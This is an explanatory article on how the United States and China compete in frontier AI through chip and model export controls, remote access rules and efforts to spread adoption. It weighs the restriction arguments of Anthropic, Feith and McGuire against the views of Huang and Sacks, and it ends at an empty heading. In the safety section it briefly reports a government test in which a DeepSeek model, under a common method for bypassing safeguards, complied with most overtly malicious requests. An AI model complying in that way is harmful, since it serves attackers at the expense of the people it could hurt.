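# Keeping a lead in frontier AI: restricting access, spreading adoption, and what more compute can do

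## What a lead in AI consists of and how states try to keep it

A country whose companies build the most capable AI systems can try to stay ahead in two ways. It can withhold what its rivals need to catch up, above all advanced chips and finished AI models. It can also try to get as much of the world as possible, including its own firms and public offices, to use its technology. These approaches sometimes conflict, because when a government blocks chip sales to foreign buyers, its own companies lose those sales. The main example is the competition between the United States, whose companies built the strongest models between 2022 and 2026, and China, whose companies were the closest behind.

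Washington limited access twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, a step without precedent according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In November the department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Yet the official announcement of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

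Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, testified on 3 December 2026 at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. Nvidia earns money from foreign sales, so Huang has a stake in the first principle.

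### The basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. For a January 2025 rule, the Commerce Department defined them as numbers that "help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can drop out of this group when better ones appear. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples.

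In training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts its weights step by step to improve the outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Both need compute, the computing power of thousands of specialised chips, and so do the experiments developers run to find better methods. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it among these uses. Some chips suit one use better than the others. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 it is based on, but its memory makes it well suited to inference. People usually measure the compute used in a training run in arithmetical operations. The rule of January 2025 set its threshold for models at 10^26 operations.

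Most American frontier developers keep their weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of such a closed model can cut a customer off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and nobody can recall the copies. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in them, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

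The AI stack is the set of layers a customer needs to use AI: chips, data centres, models and applications. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes exporting the "full AI technology stack", in which it includes technical standards, to countries that join an American alliance. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose such packages. Fudan University's commentary *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) interprets the invitation and tighter review of chip exports as two halves of a "dual-track approach". Packages matter to the policy because customers can get the layers from different countries. For example, a foreign company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.

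Adoption is the spread of AI into regular use by firms, governments and people. A company that tries a chatbot for a month and drops it has not adopted it. Many writers call this process diffusion, but that word also appears in the name of a US regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and some model weights. The government announced four months later that it was rescinding the rule (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

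### What a country can lead in

A country can be ahead in the capability of its best models, in compute, in the use of AI at home, or in its share of world markets for chips, models and services. "Lead" on its own means the amount of time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. An advantage in use or in markets needs a separate name because it can grow while the lead in models shrinks, or shrink while that lead grows.

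Chinese companies, for example, lead in publishing open-weight models, which gives them a route to customers abroad, but the strongest models overall have remained closed and American. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not reach the most severe level of intrusion on any of 41 hacking tasks. The most capable closed models, which the testers ran with safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. A country with no frontier developer could also lead the United States in domestic use by putting foreign models to work in more of its offices and factories.

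Compute is hard to assign to a country. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, write that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. But a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country, and that compute helps build Chinese models but isn't included in counts of the chips inside China. A country that only keeps the chips it has also falls behind, because the cost of training at the leading edge has grown by a factor of between two and three and a half each year, according to an estimate Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

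A single sale can also raise one of these measures and lower another. When an American company sells an advanced chip to a Chinese buyer, it increases both the American share of the world market and China's compute. If factories are already working at their limit, the sale may also make an American buyer wait. In January 2026, the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under a rule that addresses this risk. An exporter must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to customers in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

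### Two ways to measure the gap

When people say that one country is "a year behind" another in AI, they may mean that the leader had the follower's current capability a year ago (the backward-looking gap) or that the follower will need another year to reach the leader's current capability (the forward-looking gap).

Suppose the leader's best model scored 50 on a test in January 2025 and 80 in January 2026, when the follower's best model scored 50. The backward-looking gap is twelve months, and anyone with both sets of scores can calculate it. The forward-looking gap depends on how fast the follower climbs from 50 to 80. At the leader's past pace of 30 points a year, the follower will also need twelve months. If it is short of chips and gains only 15 points a year, it will need two years. If it can copy the leader's methods, or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model (a technique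 called distillation), it might gain 60 points a year and reach 80 in six months.

All three futures are consistent with the same backward-looking gap. A measure that starts to slow the follower in January 2026 therefore changes the forward-looking gap immediately, but does not change the backward-looking gap on that day. The forward-looking gap matters more for many decisions, but it is a forecast, and two people who agree on every past score can disagree about it. It also refers to a fixed target, and by the time the follower reaches 80, the leader will probably have a higher score.

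### Where a government can cut access

A government can intervene at four points between the factory and the user: the machines that make chips, the chips, rented compute, and finished models or their weights. American law uses licences at most of these points. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, lists the goods that need a licence and keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special limits. Some applications face a presumption of denial, so the exporter should expect a refusal, while officials weigh others case by case. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The "foreign direct product rule" extends US licensing to certain items that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment, even if those items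 never enter the United States.

Chipmaking machines are the part of the AI supply chain furthest from the user. The most demanding of them print circuit patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light, and a country without them will struggle to make advanced chips however good its designers are. Because the Netherlands and Japan are important suppliers, Washington negotiated with both governments to align their controls with its own. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would go further in the same direction, according to *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The existing controls cover only part of the trade. American exports of chipmaking machines to China were $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research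 Service, whose figures exclude sales through third countries. The United States has also controlled chip-design software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Regulators set performance limits on chips, and designers respond with chips that meet them. The October 2022 controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the Commerce Department changed the test to consider a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and Nvidia announced the H20. Chips can also be smuggled past the controls. Huang told the senators in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman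 and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Rented compute, or remote access, raises a different problem because no chip is shipped to the customer. The customer logs in to a data centre in another country, runs a training job there and downloads the result. A rule about shipments to China does not obviously apply to a shipment to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company will be the main user. The November 2026 rule addresses this by tying the licence to what the data centre will do with the chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

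A government can restrict a finished model by controlling its weights or access to it as a service. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. The developer of a closed model grants access over the internet request by request and can end it the same day. The January 2025 framework covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The June 2026 order applied even to using a model, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described as new legal ground. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. Companies can also choose to restrict their own models. Neither governments nor companies can recall an open-weight model after its release.

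Some measures along this chain take effect much faster than others. Blocking access to a model cuts off its users at once, while a ban on new chipmaking machines leaves existing factories running and may take years to affect the quality of models. China also controls exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, which manufacturers elsewhere need. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

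### US policy from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its policy on chip sales several times, most visibly in 2025. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April of that year and allowed them again in July, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August it approved sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The government's share of these sales was to be 25 per cent, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

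| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration required licences for exports of certain advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | It extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits. | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | It added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. | Congressional Research Service |
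| 15 January 2025 | It published the AI Diffusion Rule. | Miller & Chevalier |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China. | Becher |
| 13 May 2025 | It announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. | Miller & Chevalier |
| July 2025 | It issued the AI Action Plan, with its call to export the full AI stack, and reopened the way for H20 sales. | Miller & Chevalier; Becher |
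| August 2025 | It approved sales to China of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, for 15 per cent of the proceeds. | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 13 January 2026 | The Commerce Department moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. | Bureau of Industry and Security |
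| 16 March 2026 | The department invited proposals for full-stack export packages. | Fudan University |
| 2 April 2026 | Members of Congress introduced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking machines. | FDD |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models. | Mayer Brown |
| 30 June 2026 | The department ended that restriction. | Digital Policy Alert |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule on rented chips took effect and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. | Morrison Foerster |
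| 3 December 2026 | Senators questioned Huang about chip smuggling and Nvidia's compliance with export controls. | Mollman and Feldman |

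## The case for restricting access

Supporters of tighter limits on chips and models want the United States to widen its lead over China. Most of them rely on the same chain of premises:

1. Compute is the scarcest input to frontier AI.
2. China cannot make enough of it.
3. The United States and its allies can close the remaining routes around their controls.
4. An early advantage compounds.
5. The time gained is worth having.

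The fullest statement of this argument is *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. Two former White House officials, David Feith of the Hudson Institute and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, recommend similar measures on partly different grounds. The argument's conclusion depends on all five premises. If Chinese companies can rent as many chips as they like in Malaysia, for instance, it hardly matters how few China makes.

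### From scarce chips to a lead

Anthropic grants that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that these are of little use without chips, because most gains in AI capability have come from using more compute and companies also need compute to serve their customers. Feith (2026) was slightly more guarded in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He listed compute alongside talent, capital, energy and data, and said compute was likely to decide the contest.

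China is short of AI chips because its factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The evidence is less independent than the number of people citing it suggests. McGuire gives 4 per cent as his own estimate. Feith cites McGuire when comparing Chinese and American chips, but takes a still lower estimate of Huawei's output from another think tank.

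Critics often reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls, so Beijing would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. That is a good reason to think lifting the controls would not end the effort, but the controls could still add to it, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else.

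Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded on the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that Chinese chips would probably catch up over ten to fifteen years. He thought this almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects that timetable in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). His historical research found that electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, export controls are less useful, and an independent Chinese chip industry becomes a more serious drawback.

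So Amodei and Ding could agree about Chinese factories and still disagree about the policy. Amodei's side of the timing dispute has since gained some support. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But Ding's main doubt is about how fast armies and firms can absorb new capabilities, and faster progress in the laboratory doesn't settle that.

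The known ways around the controls are smuggling, renting chips abroad and distillation, and some of them are legal. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in April 2026 that China was lawfully obtaining large volumes of advanced AI chips. This helps the case for restriction in one respect, because Washington can close a legal route by writing a rule, as it did for much rented compute in November. Smuggling is harder to stop because enforcement takes investigators and help from other governments. Controlling chipmaking machines is harder still. Feith says American controls cannot fully work while Dutch and Japanese suppliers keep selling China tools, parts and servicing.

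Anthropic claims that a lead in compute compounds, because a company with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and then use its better models to design the next ones. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, went further in testimony to the House committee, saying that the first country whose AI meaningfully speeds up its own improvement will gain an advantage "that may never be closed". McGuire also expects the gap to widen, but within limits, because Chinese companies learn more from distillation as American models get stronger.

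### Anthropic's four fronts and two scenarios

Anthropic avoids describing the competition as a race with a finish line. It describes a continuing contest on four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries develop the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries put AI to work most effectively in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** which countries supply the AI stack that the world economy runs on.
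- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable through the economic change.

Anthropic ranks model intelligence first because it expects the most capable models to matter most to the balance of power and to attract the most customers. It adds that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad.

The paper's target is a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. Its estimate of the lead in May 2026 was "at least several months". The estimate measures how long before that date American models had reached the level of China's models. The target partly measures how long China will take to catch up, since in Anthropic's favourable scenario China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

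In the favourable scenario, Washington has cut off most smuggling and offshore access, and the American lead is growing. Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. The United States and its allies use the time to repair their computer networks and set international rules. Their lead attracts partners and scientists, who help extend it.

In the unfavourable scenario, China's chip factories are still weak, but its models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them, buying them under licence and distilling American models. Because these developers can use American chips at home, China can export its own older chips to data centres in poorer countries, where they run cheap Chinese models. Beijing has also moved faster to put AI into its economy and its armed forces.

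The scenarios show how much Anthropic thinks depends on American policy, but they are less reliable as forecasts because each gives one side good results on nearly every front at once. The United States could have a two-year lead in models while China sells more AI to the rest of the world, or a six-month lead while American firms adopt AI faster than Chinese ones. Ding calls the choice between the two scenarios a false dichotomy. He also doubts that the American and Chinese stacks are separate, noting that the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from China's Moonshot. The research firm Rhodium Group makes a different criticism in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, saying it was hubris for Washington to believe it could "lock in" its advantage.

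Anthropic makes three recommendations:

- **Close the loopholes.** Governments should tighten the controls on chipmaking machines, act against smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, and spend more on enforcement.
- **Restrict access to models and deter distillation.** Congress could make clear that large-scale distillation by deception is illegal, and help American developers share information about it with one another and with the government.
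- **Promote exports of American AI.** Foreign governments and companies that build on American technology now will leave less room for Chinese suppliers later.

Restricting access to chips would also make it harder to train a model on another model's outputs, because that training takes many chips. Anthropic's position includes wider adoption as well as restriction.

### Where Feith and McGuire differ

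Feith handled technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to his official testimony. He is concerned with economic growth, military power and governments' ability to track and coerce individuals. He warns that a government with advanced AI could combine a person's voice recordings, location, purchases and medical records, and that Beijing could use such systems without the restraints of elections or courts and then export them. He sets no target for the size of the lead and does not claim that a lead would make AI safer.

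He also gives more weight than Anthropic does to chipmaking machines, which he says may be the most important issue in export control. China can use a machine to make chips for years, whereas buying a finished chip only adds to the computing power it has now. His other complaints are mostly about how the government administers the controls. Additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The government had also shelved a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. When it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently left Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore free to buy servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200.

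Feith asked the senators to pass six bills. Four deal with how China obtains compute: direct sales of chips, smuggling, remote access and purchases of chipmaking machines. A fifth deals with distillation, and the sixth would keep Chinese equipment out of chip factories that American taxpayers support.

McGuire, who helped design the original controls in the Biden White House, said in a podcast interview that the aim should be as large a lead as possible (Mallaby, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*). Anthropic's head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), had used almost the same words before the Senate in December 2025, five months before the company published its range of 12 to 24 months.

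McGuire gives a more concrete reason than Anthropic for wanting more time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human researcher. In *China's own Mythos is coming* (Financial Times, 2026), McGuire wrote that Chinese models were about seven months behind, so the United States had seven months to repair its systems before China had a similar model. He argued that tighter controls could extend this to 18 months or more, and that each extra month would protect more banks, hospitals and power grids. But he assumes that China will need seven months to match Mythos because its models matched American models from seven months earlier, and the time needed to catch up could be different.

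By December the concern had spread to encryption. The National Security Agency had just told operators of national security systems to replace some of their encryption immediately because of advances in AI. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports McGuire's argument that a one-year lead would give the world less than a year for work it had expected to take ten, while a two-year lead could greatly reduce the number of systems still exposed when China caught up. This is perhaps the easiest version of the last premise to accept because, although it depends on the owners of those systems making the repairs, it does not require AI to improve itself without limit or the United States to stay ahead permanently.

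McGuire also wants stricter measures than Anthropic spells out. He would end all sales of AI chips to China, including the H200, and block all Chinese access to American models. He would require licences worldwide for large chip orders from buyers the government doesn't trust. Even after the November rule, Chinese firms inside the United States could still buy advanced chips without a licence, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

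### A lead as time for caution

Anthropic adds a safety argument, which Amodei explained most plainly in the interview with Schneider. If the United States were two years ahead, American developers could spend six months making sure their systems are safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, opponents of safety laws could argue that any delay would give China the lead, and Amodei thought they would be right about that. Congress can pass a law requiring all American companies to be careful, but no similar authority can bind both the United States and China.

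A country can stay ahead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster leaves less time for testing. Amodei favoured export controls because slowing the rival allows more time for it, though he acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic supports the argument with evidence about Chinese practice. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings are reasons to worry about Chinese models at the frontier, but they provide little evidence about whether American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful.

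A lead over China does not compel AI developers to slow down, because they also compete with one another. The United States was ahead when Amodei wrote his September essay, yet he thought developers were moving too fast and asked democratic governments to help the companies agree on limits. He argued that extra time had become more valuable than in 2023, because current models misbehave in ways researchers can study and try to correct.

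A more serious reply is that pursuing a lead may speed up the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that leading gives his company more influence over other developers' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A country's pursuit of a lead may have the same effect. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks how China would respond to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants the United States to have. If Chinese leaders believe that an early advantage compounds, they have a strong reason to spend more, steal more and test less before the gap becomes permanent.

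Restrictions may also make agreements harder. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the state-run Global Times that Amodei wants China's cooperation on pacing AI while trying to slow China down (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Ding adds that tighter chip controls could hurt cooperation most if governments come to rely on devices inside chips to verify agreements. He also doubts that having fewer close competitors always improves safety, citing a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors sometimes reduce the danger. That result, however, concerns the number of teams in a race, not the distance between the first two.

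McGuire argues that managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than a large American advantage, because Beijing sees arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union. He still favours talks on narrow problems. During the Cold War, the United States kept its nuclear technology from Moscow but eventually shared the locks that prevent an unauthorised launch. In a modest parallel, the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while keeping its ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Controls therefore don't rule out all cooperation, though a hotline requires much less of either side than an agreement to slow down.

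### Why successful controls have left a small gap

Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful", yet estimates the American lead at several months. Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022, told McGuire that a lag of three to six months hardly matters, because the time countries take to put a model to use may differ by more than that.

Anthropic replies that smuggling, rented compute and distillation have kept the gap small. McGuire adds that the controls were always meant to tighten over time. A developer could build a good model in 2025 with relatively few chips, but each new generation needs more. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Both would also say that the gap should be compared with the one that would exist without controls, which might be zero.

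The evidence for the reply is suggestive so far. Chinese executives complain about their shortage of chips, prosecutors have charged three people over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. This shows that Chinese companies go to great trouble to get American chips, but it doesn't show how many months they have gained by doing so.

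Working that out requires knowing how much of the compute behind the leading Chinese models came by each route. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026, McGuire wrote that the number of diverted chips was the most important thing for the hearings to establish, and that Huang could not or would not supply it. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips were smuggled, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

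The November rule offers a better test. If rented chips explain much of the small gap, the Chinese developers that trained abroad should begin to fall behind both American companies and Chinese rivals that own their chips. This would take some time to show, since models already in training would still be released. If American companies block distillation, Chinese models should weaken most in the skills they had copied. If the gap is still only a few months in 2028, after most of these routes have closed, the better explanation would be Chinese ingenuity or the fact that following is easier than leading.

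The danger is that supporters of the controls can always blame any failure on leaks, since some will always remain. Their case would be stronger if they said now how much enforcement they would consider enough. McGuire's forecast for 2027 and 2028 comes closest to doing this, although he offered it only as a possibility.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and some of its potential customers could use cheaper Chinese ones instead, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times report that Stan describes. Limits on Chinese compute make those models worse, and limits on distillation stop competitors from selling imitations of Anthropic's models. Anthropic also buys enormous numbers of chips, and McGuire says every American AI company is short of them, so it may gain when Nvidia has fewer other customers.

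Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. Ding is troubled by the company's effect on the debate because, he writes, several of the Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work there and other experts hope to.

Anthropic's commercial interests do not all favor restrictions. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission, and the government's order of June 2026 showed that restrictions on models can cut off the company's own foreign users. Feith and McGuire, who work at think tanks and do not sell models, want limits at least as strict.

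## The case for broad adoption

Supporters of broad adoption want the world's developers, companies and governments to build on American AI, and they think wide limits on sales push those customers towards Chinese suppliers. In the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), Ron Wright, a co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, argued within a few paragraphs that lost sales shrink research budgets, that Chinese rivals fill the gap when American firms leave, and that customers rarely abandon a technology once they have built on it. Others add that customers who fear losing access will look for another supplier, or that a country gains more power from using AI than from inventing it. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and some are poor reasons to sell chips to China.

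Supporters of broad adoption also disagree about China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang would sell China advanced chips but give American buyers the first chance at the newest. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, would sell China only older chips. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants to export the whole AI stack but keep high-end chips from China. Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former Senate intelligence committee official, write mainly about finished models, which they would keep open to the world.

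### Sales pay for the next generation

A chip designer that sells to more customers can spend more on its next chip. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, sides with Huang partly because foreign revenue, it argues, pays for research and talent. Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks at the White House, argued that American sales in China also slow Huawei's progress by taking revenue from it. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) noted that Washington was inconsistent in also demanding a cut of Nvidia's Chinese sales, which left Nvidia with less to spend.

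A sale to China helps fund American research only if it brings in money that Nvidia would not have earned anyway, which is doubtful when factories are at full capacity. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that Nvidia fills orders roughly in the order they arrive and does not raise its prices when demand is high. A Chinese order for a scarce chip therefore delays another buyer's order, and Nvidia earns about the same. An older chip might avoid this problem if it came from production lines that newer chips no longer need, though the two could still compete for memory.

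For Nvidia's sales in China to advance research, the extra money must also go to projects that would otherwise go unfunded. Supporters of restriction can reply that Nvidia already has more money than it can use. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei. Nvidia had just reported that quarterly revenue was up 85 per cent to $81.62 billion and announced an $80 billion share buyback, according to a CNBC story carried by Ubirata Online. Chinese revenue would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

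Nvidia has a large commercial interest in this argument. A new licence requirement led it to write down $5.5 billion of inventory in April 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* put the company's at-risk Chinese revenue at $17 billion. Even the Internet Governance Project notes that Huang's judgement matches his company's interest. Huang pressed Patel to accept that any extra sale by the American technology industry is beneficial. Extra chip sales benefit Nvidia's shareholders, but whether they help the United States stay ahead depends on what the buyers do with the chips.

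Huang and Sacks also advise the president. Huang joined a White House advisory council on science and technology in March 2026, according to Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, and Reuters reported that Sacks would co-chair it. Sacks also founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Hashim (2026) found, in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, that two of the firm's executives are directors of a group that campaigns against AI regulation. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November 2026, eleven days after he resigned, President Trump welcomed the decision but urged the company to keep investigating its compliance with export controls, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*.

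### Developers stay where they have built

Programmers run AI on Nvidia chips through the company's software platform, CUDA, and the many tools built on top of it. A team that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its software. Each developer who stays with Nvidia may also produce tools that attract others. In *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025), a December radio interview, Sacks said that China's several hundred thousand AI developers would rather stay with Nvidia. If Washington forced them onto Huawei's chips, they would start writing software for Huawei.

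Huang also worries that if Nvidia loses developers in China, it will eventually lose customers in other countries. If Chinese companies tune their open-weight models for Huawei's chips, a buyer in Africa or the Middle East may find that free models run best on Chinese hardware, and buy that hardware. Huang told Patel it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei first.

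The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* notes that PyTorch, the most popular machine learning library, relies on CUDA, so people who choose the free library have a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. The paper also cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which made Chinese models the default on its phones in 2025, and GSM, a European mobile network standard that beat a technically better American one because more companies committed to it.

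Lock-in works only if switching would cost customers more than they would gain from a cheaper or better alternative. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that moving a model takes a lot of work. They may both be right, because a rich laboratory can pay for that work and a small business usually can't. If so, lock-in is probably weakest among the companies that build the best models.

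Patel also observed that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without stopping Chinese firms from catching up. Huang answered that people can easily switch car brands, but computing platforms are hard to replace. He cited x86 and Arm, the processor designs that most computers and phones use.

Lock-in also would not stop a customer from doing harm. Patel asked how lock-in would help if a Chinese company used Nvidia chips to build a model that found the flaws in American software first. Huang agreed that this would be bad and said the United States should not let it happen. He proposed two measures that do not depend on whether Chinese developers use CUDA: talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for, and plenty of the newest chips for American companies.

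### Denial gives rivals a protected market

China is the world's second-largest market for chips. Sacks told Hewitt that if Huawei has this market to itself, it will use the revenue to expand and then export cheap chips worldwide. He wanted to sell China older Nvidia chips to take customers from Huawei before that happened.

The plan depends on Beijing letting the chips in. Four days after President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He told Hewitt that the Chinese government was in effect giving Huawei a huge subsidy. Beijing now provides part of Huawei's protection from American competition, and Washington cannot remove that part by lifting its own limits. Huang says that the American controls accelerated China's chip industry. He may be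 right, but new sales would not necessarily reverse that.

The plan also depends on each American chip replacing a Chinese one. If Huawei can make as many chips as Chinese companies want, an H200 takes a sale from Huawei and adds fairly little to China's compute. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, Chinese companies will use H200s as well as Huawei's chips, so Huawei loses no revenue and China gains compute.

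Huang argues that China has plenty of chips. He told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in a record year, and that China could connect large numbers of weaker chips and power them with its abundant energy. He added that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on an ordinary amount of compute, of a kind widely available in China. Supporters of restriction reply that Huawei's output is limited by factory capacity rather than demand. If McGuire's estimate of that output is anywhere near right, most H200s sold to China would add to its chip supply.

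Patel raised a related objection, that Huang seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were much better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, since buyers take what is available when they can't get anything better. That explains why Huawei is growing, but it doesn't show that China would do equally well with worse chips. Huang then said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, but easier programming would also save Chinese engineers time.

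### Customers who fear losing access look elsewhere

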